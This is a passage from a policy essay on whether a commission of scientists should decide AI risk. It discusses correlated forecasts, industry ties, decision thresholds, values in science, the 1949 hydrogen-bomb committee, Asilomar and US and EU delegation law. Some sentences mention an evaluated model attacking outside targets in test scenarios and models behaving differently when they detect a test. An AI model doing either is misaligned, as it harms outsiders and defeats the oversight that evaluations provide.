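In an extreme example, Kauk put the AI Impacts question about extinction to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers had five times the standard deviation. But the models had learned from much of the same text, probably including the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, polls or the like. Kauk therefore doubts that the models gave independent judgments, and asking all 241 adds very little to asking the first few.

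A simple formula measures this effect. Suppose that *n* members each estimate some quantity, that their errors average zero and all have the same variance, and that the errors of any two members have correlation *r*. (The letter stood for something else, the expert's remaining uncertainty, in the model of delegation.) The variance of the panel's average error is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times the variance for one member. With independent members, *r* is zero and the variance is just 1/*n* times as large. The panel is therefore as accurate as an independent panel of this size:

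effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 40 members and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 40/12.7, or about three. The table gives some other cases.

| Members | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The effective number of members never rises above 1/*r*, however many join. If the correlation *r* is 0.3, going from 40 members to 100 barely raises the effective number.

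The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. Measuring *r* requires comparing forecasts with outcomes, which is possible for next year's test scores but not for extinction. The formula also assumes that the panel takes a simple average, but members of a real commission argue, and one who spots a mistake can correct the other 39. If all the members lean the same way, so that their errors don't average zero, the panel is less accurate than the formula suggests, and this can happen even when members disagree widely.

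### Knowledge from outside machine learning

One way to lower the correlation is to add people whose knowledge comes from other kinds of work or study. Many questions about AI risk also require their knowledge. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how a major AI-driven disaster would happen, its panel most often named errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. A machine-learning researcher can say whether a model can write malicious code for a power station, but may not know whether the station's operators would notice it, how long the power would be out, or what the outage would cost.

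People who want forecasts about weapons already consult experts outside AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity how far language models might raise the risk of a man-made epidemic, and described the study in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* draws on 111 national security practitioners.

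Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, go further and argue that no single research tradition can estimate these risks. Nuclear engineers learned to break an accident into smaller failures, estimate the probability of each and combine the probabilities. That method works when people can list in advance how a machine might fail, which they can't do for a general-purpose AI system. Computer security specialists designed their methods for human attackers. Jackson and colleagues also say that technical questions are closely tied to institutional ones, such as who checks a risk estimate and how much a company must reveal to the people checking it. Answering the institutional questions takes some knowledge of law and public administration.

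A scientists-only commission could still include much of this knowledge, since biologists and academic economists would qualify. But it would exclude people whose knowledge comes from practice, such as a lawyer who has prosecuted companies or an official who has run an inspection service.

Whether such people would improve the commission's judgment depends on how accurate they are and how their errors relate to everyone else's. Suppose practitioners replace 20 of the 40 scientists in the earlier example. They are as accurate as the scientists, and their errors have the same correlation of 0.3 with one another but none with the scientists' errors. The panel's effective number then rises from about three to about six. Less accurate practitioners would also improve the panel, as long as the variance of their errors was less than about 2.8 times that of the scientists' errors. But if errors are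 as closely correlated between the two groups as within each group, equally accurate practitioners don't improve the panel, and less accurate ones make it worse.

Variety can make a panel's average estimate better or worse. Suppose an AI failure would do $10 billion of damage. A computer scientist guesses $14 billion and an economist guesses $8 billion, so their average is $11 billion, which is closer than either guess. If a third member then guesses $20 billion, the panel is more diverse, but its average rises to $14 billion, four times as far from the truth as before.

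Some supporters of diversity make a stronger claim. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem and a computer simulation in which a random group of problem-solvers beat a group of the best individual ones, because the best tended to think alike and get stuck in the same places. The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that the theorem's assumptions almost contain its conclusion, and that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, not diversity. Her criticism seems right, at least for commissions, because the simulation assumes that everyone recognises a better answer once somebody finds it, and people who disagree about extinction have no such way to settle the matter. It is better to argue for including practitioners one question at a time, by asking what each would know that the scientists don't.

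### Company money and company knowledge

Scientists' errors may also be related because so many work for the same industry. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in the journal *Science* that almost 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. They also reported that American government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, about what Google's parent company spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Stanford University's AI Index attributed nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from 60% the year before.

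These figures mean that an academic may depend on a company for a grant, access to a model, or her students' future jobs, even if she has never been on its payroll. They don't prove that companies distort what researchers believe. A commission that wanted to exclude "industry scientists" would have to decide which of these ties count. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI faces the same problem.

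Industry staff in Field's survey were the most likely to call the risks overstated, as one would expect if company money makes people play them down, but academics weren't far behind. Some of the loudest warnings come from inside the companies. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned figures of about 10–25% in interviews, though *The Economics of p(doom)* remarks that they still continue to build AI.

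So a financial tie may affect a scientist's view of the remedy more than her view of the danger. An employee can sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone and also that the answer is for careful companies like hers to stay ahead. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. He may well be right about his work, but anyone in his position would have a strong motive to think so. His colleague Mary Phuong tells listeners to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Both spoke in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which admits its sample is not representative.

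Barring everyone with industry ties is the simplest remedy, but it would exclude much of the knowledge that people want from a scientists-only commission. Company staff know how their employer trained a model, what went wrong in unpublished tests, and what it plans to release next. Outsiders, including AISI, often learn these things late or only with the company's permission.

Former employees could partly solve the problem. Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, so he presumably knows a lot about how both companies work. But his knowledge will soon be out of date, and people who resign in protest aren't representative of everyone who leaves. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about a half, but his job at AISI would rule him out.

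The commission could instead question company scientists as witnesses without giving them a vote. It would then have the same problem as a minister advised by a biased expert, unless it could check their answers.

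## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Suppose the members of a scientists-only commission settled all their disagreements, saw every company's private test results, and concluded that a new AI model had a 2% chance of causing a disaster. To choose whether to allow the model, they would still have to decide how bad the disaster would be compared with the loss from blocking a model that was safe after all.

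### A rule for deciding

Call the probability that the model is dangerous *p*. If the commission blocks a safe model, society loses *C*, which includes things like delayed medicines and lost income. If the commission allows a dangerous one, society loses *L*. Blocking therefore has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*, and allowing has an expected loss of *pL*. The commission should block the model when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

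*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of *L* to *C*, so the table sets *C* at 1. In both rows *p* is 2%.

| *L* | Threshold | Expected loss if allowed | Expected loss if blocked | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.40 | 0.98 | Allow |
| 200 | 0.5% | 4.00 | 0.98 | Block |

Two commissioners can agree on every fact about the model and still have reason to vote differently. One who thinks the disaster would be 20 times as bad as a needless ban should vote to allow the model, while one who thinks it would be 200 times as bad should vote to block it. The second might be counting people who would have been born later while the first counts only people alive today, and a doctorate in computer science doesn't help them decide whom to count.

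The rule also shows when disagreement about *p* matters. The reader who commented on Hanania's article thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction called for much the same response. That is true if *L* is more than 49 times *C*, which puts both figures above the threshold, or less than about 4.9 times *C*, which puts both below it. If *L* is between those values, someone who believes 2% should allow the model and someone who believes 17% should block it. The reader was therefore assuming something about values, probably that extinction is so bad that *L* must be enormous.

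The rule is open to moral objections. It adds up losses regardless of who bears them, so it measures a company's lost profit and a stranger's injury on the same scale. Someone who thinks it wrong to expose people to a risk of death without their consent would reject this calculation, however large *C* was.

It also assumes that blocking works. If the company can release the model from another country, a ban may prevent only a tenth of the damage, so the loss it avoids falls from 200 to 20. With *p* at 2%, allowing the release then becomes the better choice. Diplomats and regulators probably know more than computer scientists about whether a ban would work, but a scientists-only commission would deny them a vote.

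### Value judgments inside the science

Scientists could supply *p* and politicians could supply *C* and *L*. But philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can supply *p* without making their own value judgments.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid making value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much stronger evidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles was sound. He also wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had been that a test wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

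Galison and Bernstein (1989) recount in *In Any Light* that the physicist Edward Teller's first rough equations for a hydrogen bomb suggested it might ignite light elements in the earth's crust. By the summer of 1942, more realistic calculations had removed the worry, but somebody still had to judge that those calculations were good enough to rely on.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should report probabilities and let other people act on them, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. One hypothesis can matter to many decisions, and a mistake will do more harm in some than in others, so no single standard of evidence could suit them all. On this view, AISI should report how often GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets and let ministers, companies and insurers decide whether that is too often.

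Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, so she has still made a value judgment. This is the weakest step in his argument, because a weather forecaster who is 70% confident of rain can say so without first collecting enough evidence about her own confidence.

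Jeffrey's position is weakest before anyone has a probability to report. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas examined research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer. Three sets of pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers, in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist has to classify a borderline slide as either tumour or healthy. If she calls it a tumour whenever she is unsure, dioxin will look more dangerous and she may cause needless regulation, but if she calls it healthy, she may leave people exposed to a poison. She has to choose which mistake to risk before a statistician can calculate *p*.

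AISI's researchers made a similar choice when they wrote scenarios likely to bring out Astra's bad behaviour, which makes sense if missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. A researcher more worried about delaying a useful product might have sampled ordinary use instead. They could get very different percentages even if both reported their results honestly.

Communicating a risk requires further choices. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion on practical grounds for people who advise governments. For example, an adviser may believe that the chance of a serious accident is between 3% and 12%, but have a form that allows only "low" or "medium". She can't fill it in without thinking about what the minister will do with each answer.

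The fact that scientists already make value judgments doesn't necessarily justify letting them make the final one, though supporters of a scientists-only commission could argue that it does. Choosing how to classify a borderline slide is a much smaller decision than choosing how many deaths to risk, and someone without scientific training can review the classification once the scientists have explained it. Douglas argues in later work that scientists may let the consequences of errors affect how much evidence they demand, but shouldn't treat a belief as true because they would like it to be. That standard is easier to enforce if people with different values can see the scientists' choices. Rudner wanted scientists to make their value judgments openly because he thought they would otherwise make them haphazardly.

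### Questions that science can't answer

Sometimes scientists can't supply *p* at all. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask in scientific language but that science can't answer. In one of his examples, standard-setting bodies had decided that a yearly radiation dose of about 150 millirem was acceptable for members of the public. Experiments at much higher doses suggested that this dose would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent, if the effect was proportional to the dose. Checking this directly with 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice.

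The chance of a catastrophic reactor accident raised a similar problem. Engineers estimated it at about one in ten million per reactor per year by working out how separate parts might fail together. At that rate, 1,000 reactors would have to run for 10,000 years to produce one such accident, on average. Weinberg also pointed out that the engineers couldn't prove they had thought of every way a reactor could fail.

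Software is easier to test than mice or reactors, but proving that a failure is rare takes just as many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a model attacks outsiders in fewer than one run in a million, a laboratory needs about three million runs without an attack. Those runs would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the same way when it detected a test.

A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had confused questions science can never answer with those it can't answer yet. The difference matters when a commission is deciding whether to wait for more research. Researchers may eventually learn how to tell whether a model has detected that it is in a simulation, so the commission could reasonably order a delay while they try, but it would be pointless to wait for a measured probability of extinction,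 because science can never provide one.

Weinberg wanted different procedures for different kinds of question. Scientists should settle scientific questions among themselves. Trans-scientific questions of fact, which science can't answer, should go to formal hearings where opposing experts can challenge each other. Politicians should settle conflicts of values, such as whether a supersonic airliner is worth its cost. He thought a scientist's most important duty was to say where science ends, and he complained that scientists often wouldn't. In a bitter dispute over low doses of radiation, for example, neither side was quite willing to admit that the question was unanswerable.

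Weinberg also thought that outsiders could improve safety. American reactors had strong containment shells, while Soviet pressurised-water reactors had lacked them until recently because Soviet engineers insisted that the accident the shells were designed for was not credible. Weinberg gave public debate some of the credit for American caution, but admitted that an influential expert committee on reactor safety might explain the difference by itself. Public debate also had a drawback, since political pressure could force a decision on emergency cooling systems before researchers had finished arguing about the experiments.

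Nobody else can answer trans-scientific questions either, which weakens Weinberg's argument as a case against a scientists-only commission. A jury can't work out the chance of a reactor accident, and an engineer who can't measure it may at least know which guesses are implausible. Weinberg wanted to include the public because the answers affect everyone, so everyone has some right to be heard. That right would hold even if public debate made decisions slightly worse.

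### Whether knowledge gives anyone the right to decide

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), Robert Dahl rejected "guardianship", his name for rule by a small group of better-qualified people. He rejected it even for nuclear strategy, which seemed a good case for it because mistakes could kill millions and few citizens could master the physics or the military doctrine. Besides knowing how to achieve goals, guardians must know which goals are worth pursuing and be decent enough to pursue them when nobody can remove them from power, and training in physics doesn't provide that moral knowledge or decency.

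Dahl's argument is weakest on what should replace control by a few people. He admitted that Americans had already handed nuclear decisions to such a group, and that it was unclear how citizens could regain control they had never had. He put his hopes in a better-educated public, which led one reviewer, quoted in Prospect, to say that the book ended with a whimper. If the real choice is between a few scientists and a few presidential advisers, Dahl's objection applies to both.

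David Estlund accepts in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some people know better than others how to govern, but he denies that this entitles them to rule. A doctor may know that her neighbour ought to stop smoking, but she has no right to order him to. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that every reasonable person could accept, and reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are. Such disagreement is likely to arise easily in AI, because a citizen who distrusts one Turing Award winner can cite another who disagrees with him.

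Estlund's objection is strong against scientists who claim authority because of what they know. It is much weaker if an elected parliament sets up the commission, defines its powers and can abolish it. The commissioners could then base their authority on a law, as judges and central bankers do, rather than on their expertise. But parliament would have to tell them roughly how much risk to accept, or it would be delegating the moral choice along with the technical one.

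In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan defends rule by the knowledgeable with an analogy to juries. If a jury convicts a man without listening to the evidence, or because it dislikes his race, the state wrongs him by enforcing the verdict. Brennan argues that voters and governments also exercise power over people who can't escape it, so citizens have a right to competent decisions from them too. He suggests giving better-informed people more political power, for example through extra votes, if experiments show that this works better than democracy.

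Brennan's argument is the best philosophical support for taking AI away from ignorant legislators, but it doesn't lead naturally to a scientists-only commission. The knowledge he wants from voters is mainly about politics and social science, and many machine-learning engineers would know no more about those subjects than the average graduate. A career official who has spent twenty years regulating dangerous industries might know far more. Brennan's proposal also requires someone to write a competence test, and Field's survey suggests that whoever wrote one for AI could tilt the policy by choosing the questions.

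Philip Kitcher and Zeynep Pamuk want to keep expertise but put it under democratic direction. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" when it pursues the questions that representative citizens would choose after learning from experts and listening to each other's needs. A commission would struggle to rely on this ideal because nobody actually holds the conversation, so scientists and ministers can each claim that informed citizens would have agreed with them. Kitcher was also concerned mainly with choosing research topics, and those choices are easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous model.

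Pamuk proposes something that people could actually set up. In *Politics and Expertise* (2021) she argues that advisory committees often hide uncertainty behind an agreed text, and suggests a "science court" in which experts with opposing views argue before a jury of citizens. This resembles Weinberg's hearings, except that the citizens give the verdict. The jurors would hear about disagreements that a committee might have smoothed over. They might also believe the more fluent speaker, and somebody would still have to choose the experts and the question. (Citizens' assemblies, which are larger, have similar strengths and problems.)

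### The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb

In 1949, soon after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the American government asked a committee of scientists and engineers whether to respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The question was partly technical and partly moral. It came from the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, and went to the commission's General Advisory Committee. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, chaired the committee. Its other members included Enrico Fermi, Isidor Rabi and James Conant, a chemist who was president of Harvard.

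Eight of the nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. They heard from a senior State Department official and from military leaders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but only the scientists and engineers signed the report. In this respect the committee worked much like a scientists-only commission, except that it could only advise. The Atomic Energy Commission had also asked it to consider questions beyond physics. According to York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the commissioners asked whether the nation would use such a weapon if it could build one, and what its military value would be.

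The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a determined effort had "a better than even chance" of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but nobody could be sure it would work without building and testing one. If it did work, engineers could make it almost as powerful as they liked by adding more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. All eight members opposed an all-out effort. Six wanted the country to promise unconditionally never to build the bomb, because they thought that its danger to humanity "wholly" outweighed any military advantage and that it might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Fermi and Rabi, called it evil "in any light" but wanted to link American restraint to an international pledge.

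The committee objected to one nuclear weapon, whose main use would be to destroy whole cities. The same report recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and supported research on using a small fusion reaction to boost ordinary atomic bombs.

*Development of a “Super” Bomb*, the memorandum Lilienthal (1949) sent to President Truman, shows that the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission then split three to two. Chairman David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed going ahead. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about arms control, and to build the bomb if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. All five accepted the technical premises, including the better-than-even chance of success. Smyth, a physicist, acknowledged his "lack of special competence" on the wider questions. The commissioners told Truman that the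 decision was his.

In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), Strauss also put the chance of building a hydrogen bomb at better than 50-50, but he urged Truman to proceed at the highest priority. He thought that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. In *The United States Military Position* (1949), the Joint Chiefs of Staff also favoured finding out whether the weapon was possible. They called it intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not, and judged that military considerations "decisively outweigh" the moral objections. The generals and the scientists agreed fairly closely about what the bomb could do, but disagreed about how to weigh a Soviet monopoly against the danger of the weapon itself.

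They also disagreed about what Soviet leaders would do if America held back, a factual question that physics couldn't answer. The committee argued that an American hydrogen bomb wouldn't deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that the existing atomic stockpile was enough for retaliation. The second claim was partly technical, but judging the first required expertise in Soviet politics. Weinberg later used a similar example, Kennedy's need to guess Khrushchev's behaviour in the Cuban missile crisis, to illustrate what lies beyond science.

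On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had directed the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he based the decision on his responsibility as commander in chief to see that the country could defend itself.

If the committee had had the final say, the decision would have depended heavily on who its members were and when they made it. Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, also distinguished physicists, campaigned for the bomb. Galison and Bernstein found that most of the leading participants changed their minds. Fermi supported work on the weapon during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again by early 1947 and turned against it in October 1949. Oppenheimer and Conant had endorsed the government's efforts until the month before the meeting. Lawrence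 had opposed the bomb on moral grounds in 1945. There is nothing shameful about changing one's mind about such a weapon, but it would have been hard to defend a rule that bound the country to the views of six men in one particular week.

The committee's factual judgments look good in hindsight. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, about three years after the report, with roughly 1,000 times the power of the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955. York, who had directed a nuclear weapons laboratory, argued in the 1970s that following the committee's advice would have been safe. He thought that if the United States had waited to start its programme until after the large Soviet test of August 1953, it would have succeeded between September 1955 and April 1956, even if the Soviet Union had kept to its 1955 date. Meanwhile the United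 States would have had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb.

York's alternative history is a guess that depends on America catching up as quickly as he supposed. He also thought restraint had much less than an even chance of leading to an agreement that stopped the hydrogen bomb altogether, though he believed the possible benefit justified a small risk. Someone who accepts all his estimates still has to decide how much national danger to accept for an unlikely but enormous gain. Truman had no special insight into that choice, but voters could remove him from office.

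In practice they had little chance to judge the choice before Truman made it. The debate was secret, and many scientists complained that they couldn't discuss it publicly. Truman's decision had more democratic legitimacy than the committee's advice, but it also came close to what Dahl later criticized, a small group deciding for everyone. Oppenheimer's opposition was used against him in the security investigations of 1953 and 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his clearance. Scientists who are asked for moral advice on a government's weapons may need some of the job protection that supporters of exclusion want for commissioners.

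### Asilomar and the Cambridge review board

Biologists had more control over their own field in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which caused tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until they understood the dangers better. Researchers seem to have complied, although no law required them to.

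In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. Nobody could say how likely an accident was. The meeting agreed to let most experiments go ahead, with stricter precautions for those that seemed more dangerous. Researchers would have to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory for some work, and a few experiments would have to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines along these lines in June 1976.

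Asilomar is probably the best historical evidence for letting scientists govern a risk. The scientists involved acted before any known accident, accepted delays to their own work, and designed rules that officials could adopt. But the organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda, so the meeting didn't settle some of the questions that worried outsiders most. Many participants were also judging experiments that they or their friends hoped to do. Senator Edward Kennedy praised their concern but objected that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause.

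The guidelines soon met resistance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments that needed fairly strict containment. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, opposed it, and scientists argued on both sides at crowded public hearings. In July 1976 the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier work and set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it. The board's members were local residents, none of them specialists in the research, and included a nurse, a former city councillor, a businessman and former mayor, a doctor, a structural engineer and a philosopher of science.

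The board spent months hearing evidence from scientists who disagreed with each other. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with some extra safeguards and a city committee to oversee the work. The council made these recommendations law in February. The mostly lay board had reached nearly the same decision as the experts, about seven months after the hearings.

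The scientists at Asilomar had no standing to accept a risk for people who lived next to Harvard, even if a critic could say that Cambridge lost seven months to find out that they were right. The board had some standing because the elected council had appointed it and would vote on its advice. It also gave residents a reason to trust the result, since its members had questioned the experts and had no careers in the field to protect.

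A similar board might do worse with AI. The fears about recombinant DNA turned out to be exaggerated, so the Cambridge case doesn't show whether lay members would spot a real danger that the experts had missed. The council also only had to decide on one kind of laboratory in one city, and Harvard could wait for its decision, whereas an AI company might release two new models in seven months. A board could avoid some of that delay by setting general limits in advance and having scientists test each model against them.

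The NIH's own oversight committee began in 1974 as a panel of scientists and soon added a few members from outside science. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, enlarged it to about 25 members and gave a substantial share of the seats to people with experience in fields such as law, ethics and public health. Some scientists had worried that outsiders would obstruct research, but over the next few years the enlarged committee repeatedly relaxed the rules as experiments suggested that the dangers were smaller than the scientists at Asilomar had feared.

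## Legal authority and the work of career civil servants

The scientists at Asilomar proposed rules, but others made those rules binding. The NIH made compliance with its guidelines a condition of its research grants, and the Cambridge council turned its review board's advice into local law. The largest AI companies don't depend on research grants, so a scientists-only commission could bind them only if it had legal power of its own or a government willing to act on its advice. Someone would also have to write the rules, check that companies followed them and defend them in court.

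### Why outside committees usually only advise

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers almost any panel that advises the president or a federal agency. The panel must be "fairly balanced" and not "inappropriately influenced" by the person who appoints it, as IFLScience's *RFK Jr’s Child Vaccine Policy Changes and Anti-Vaccine Advisory Panel Blocked* explains. It may only advise, unless Congress or the president has specifically given it another job. Panels made up entirely of federal employees are exempt, but the Act would cover a commission of university and company scientists.

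Whether a panel of scientists is balanced depends on its job. If it checked AISI's method for scoring simulated attacks, it could reasonably consist of people who understand such methods. If it advised on how much risk the public should bear, a consumer group could argue that it left out the people with the most at stake.

The balance rule can also protect experts from a minister. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 of the government's vaccine advisers in 2025 and then appointed replacements. Judge Brian Murphy found in March 2026 that the new committee wasn't balanced and that Kennedy had picked "distinctly unqualified" people, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). He blocked 13 of them from serving. The government says this left the committee with too few members to make recommendations, and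 the committee hadn't met by 6 October, when an appeal court heard the case. A court can therefore stop a minister from packing a scientific committee, but the country may go without the committee's advice in the meantime.

### What happens when advice becomes binding

Congress can make a panel's advice binding, but the Appointments Clause of the Constitution then applies. It covers "officers", who hold a continuing government post and exercise significant legal authority. The president must nominate principal officers, who are the most senior, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress can let a department head appoint "inferior" officers, whose work a principal officer supervises.

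The US Preventive Services Task Force shows how a panel of experts can go from giving advice to making decisions with legal force. It began in 1984 as a volunteer group, mostly doctors and nurses, that advised on matters such as cancer screening. In 2010 Congress required most private insurers to cover some of the services it recommended, at no charge to patients. Congress also said the members should be independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure. Some businesses and individuals who objected to the coverage sued, arguing that the members who decided it had not been properly appointed.

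An appeal court agreed with them, reasoning that no minister could review the Task Force's decisions, so its members were principal officers whom the Senate should have confirmed. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Kennedy v. Braidwood* in June 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court’s Appointments Clause Ruling Preserves ACA Preventive-Services Coverage Requirements* (2025), the justices held that the members were inferior officers, because the health secretary could dismiss them at will and block a recommendation before it took effect. The promise of independence meant at most that he should generally not interfere while they decided what to recommend.

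The Task Force therefore kept its binding power only because a politician could overrule it. The Congressional Research Service found no public report that any health secretary had removed a member, so the power to remove members may have been mostly theoretical. But Kennedy had just dismissed the vaccine advisers, and after the ruling his department reportedly postponed the Task Force's next meeting.

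An AI commission with binding power would face the same choice. If a cabinet secretary appointed and supervised its members, the secretary could fire them and block their decisions. If nobody supervised them, the president would have to nominate them, and senators would question them about their views before voting. In either case, a law could require the members to be scientists, but politicians would choose which ones.

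### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Until recently, commissioners could expect some protection from dismissal. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to stop presidents from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without a good reason, and dozens of other agencies had similar rules. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter because her service was inconsistent with his priorities.

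In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the president could fire Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove anyone who uses it for him. It counted three of the FTC's activities as executive: making rules with the force of law, deciding cases against companies, and suing them in federal court. An AI commission could hardly regulate without doing at least one of these.

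The Court left room for job protection at bodies that only investigate and inform, which may count as helping Congress, and at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. On the same day, it upheld the job protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The economic argument for copying the central bank is as good as it was before, but an AI commission has no comparable history, so Congress probably can't copy it for AI. American commissioners with the power to give orders probably couldn't also have secure jobs.

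The majority also doubted that job protection had ever achieved what its supporters wanted. It wrote that freeing officers from the president doesn't lead to "a promised land of technocratic governance", because they often defer to Congress instead. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the new rule. Supporters of an independent AI commission could ask the same question, and history seems a weak reason to protect officials who manage inflation but not those who would manage AI risk.

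Congress could still make a commission harder for a president to control by requiring a minimum number of members to be present for a decision, or a large majority to approve it. For example, if three of five members belonged to the president's party and every decision needed four votes, at least one member from outside the party would have to agree. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could make an agency slow or unable to act, which would be a serious drawback for one that had to respond to a dangerous model.

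In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (September 2026), Cass Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, sketched a new American regulator with these limits in mind. It would have five members, including a chair, and could investigate companies, demand regular reports, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders. Sunstein is unsure whether it should also license AI companies. He would like the commission to be independent, but thinks Congress probably lacks the constitutional authority to make it so. The president could publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause, though no court would enforce the promise.

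Sunstein calls his notes preliminary and doesn't say what professions the members should come from. Congress could fill all five seats with scientists without changing anything else in the plan. But the members would spend much of their time on fines, court challenges and the costs and benefits of rules, and might have to consult the secretaries of defence and state.

### Limits in Europe

European Union law restricts delegation in a different way. In the *Meroni* case of 1958, a steel company objected to charges under a scrap-metal scheme. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had handed the scheme to private bodies. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks, but not a wide discretion that amounted to making policy. The court was somewhat less strict in 2014, when it let the EU's financial markets agency keep an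 emergency power to restrict short selling (betting that a price will fall) because the law set detailed conditions for its use.

An EU body of scientists could therefore probably decide whether a model had crossed a threshold that the law described in detail. Its legal authority to choose the threshold would be much weaker. The AI Act avoids this problem because its scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, but the Commission decides how to respond.

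In Britain, Parliament could give a scientists-only commission almost any powers it liked, though judges could still quash decisions that exceeded those powers. The legal difficulty is smaller there, but the commission's supporters would still have to persuade Parliament to create it.

### Do scientists with power become policymakers?

By definition, a policymaker is someone who is appointed by a politician and has authority to choose public policy. A scientist whom a minister appoints to a commission with binding power meets this definition, so a commission that barred all policymakers would have to exclude its own members.

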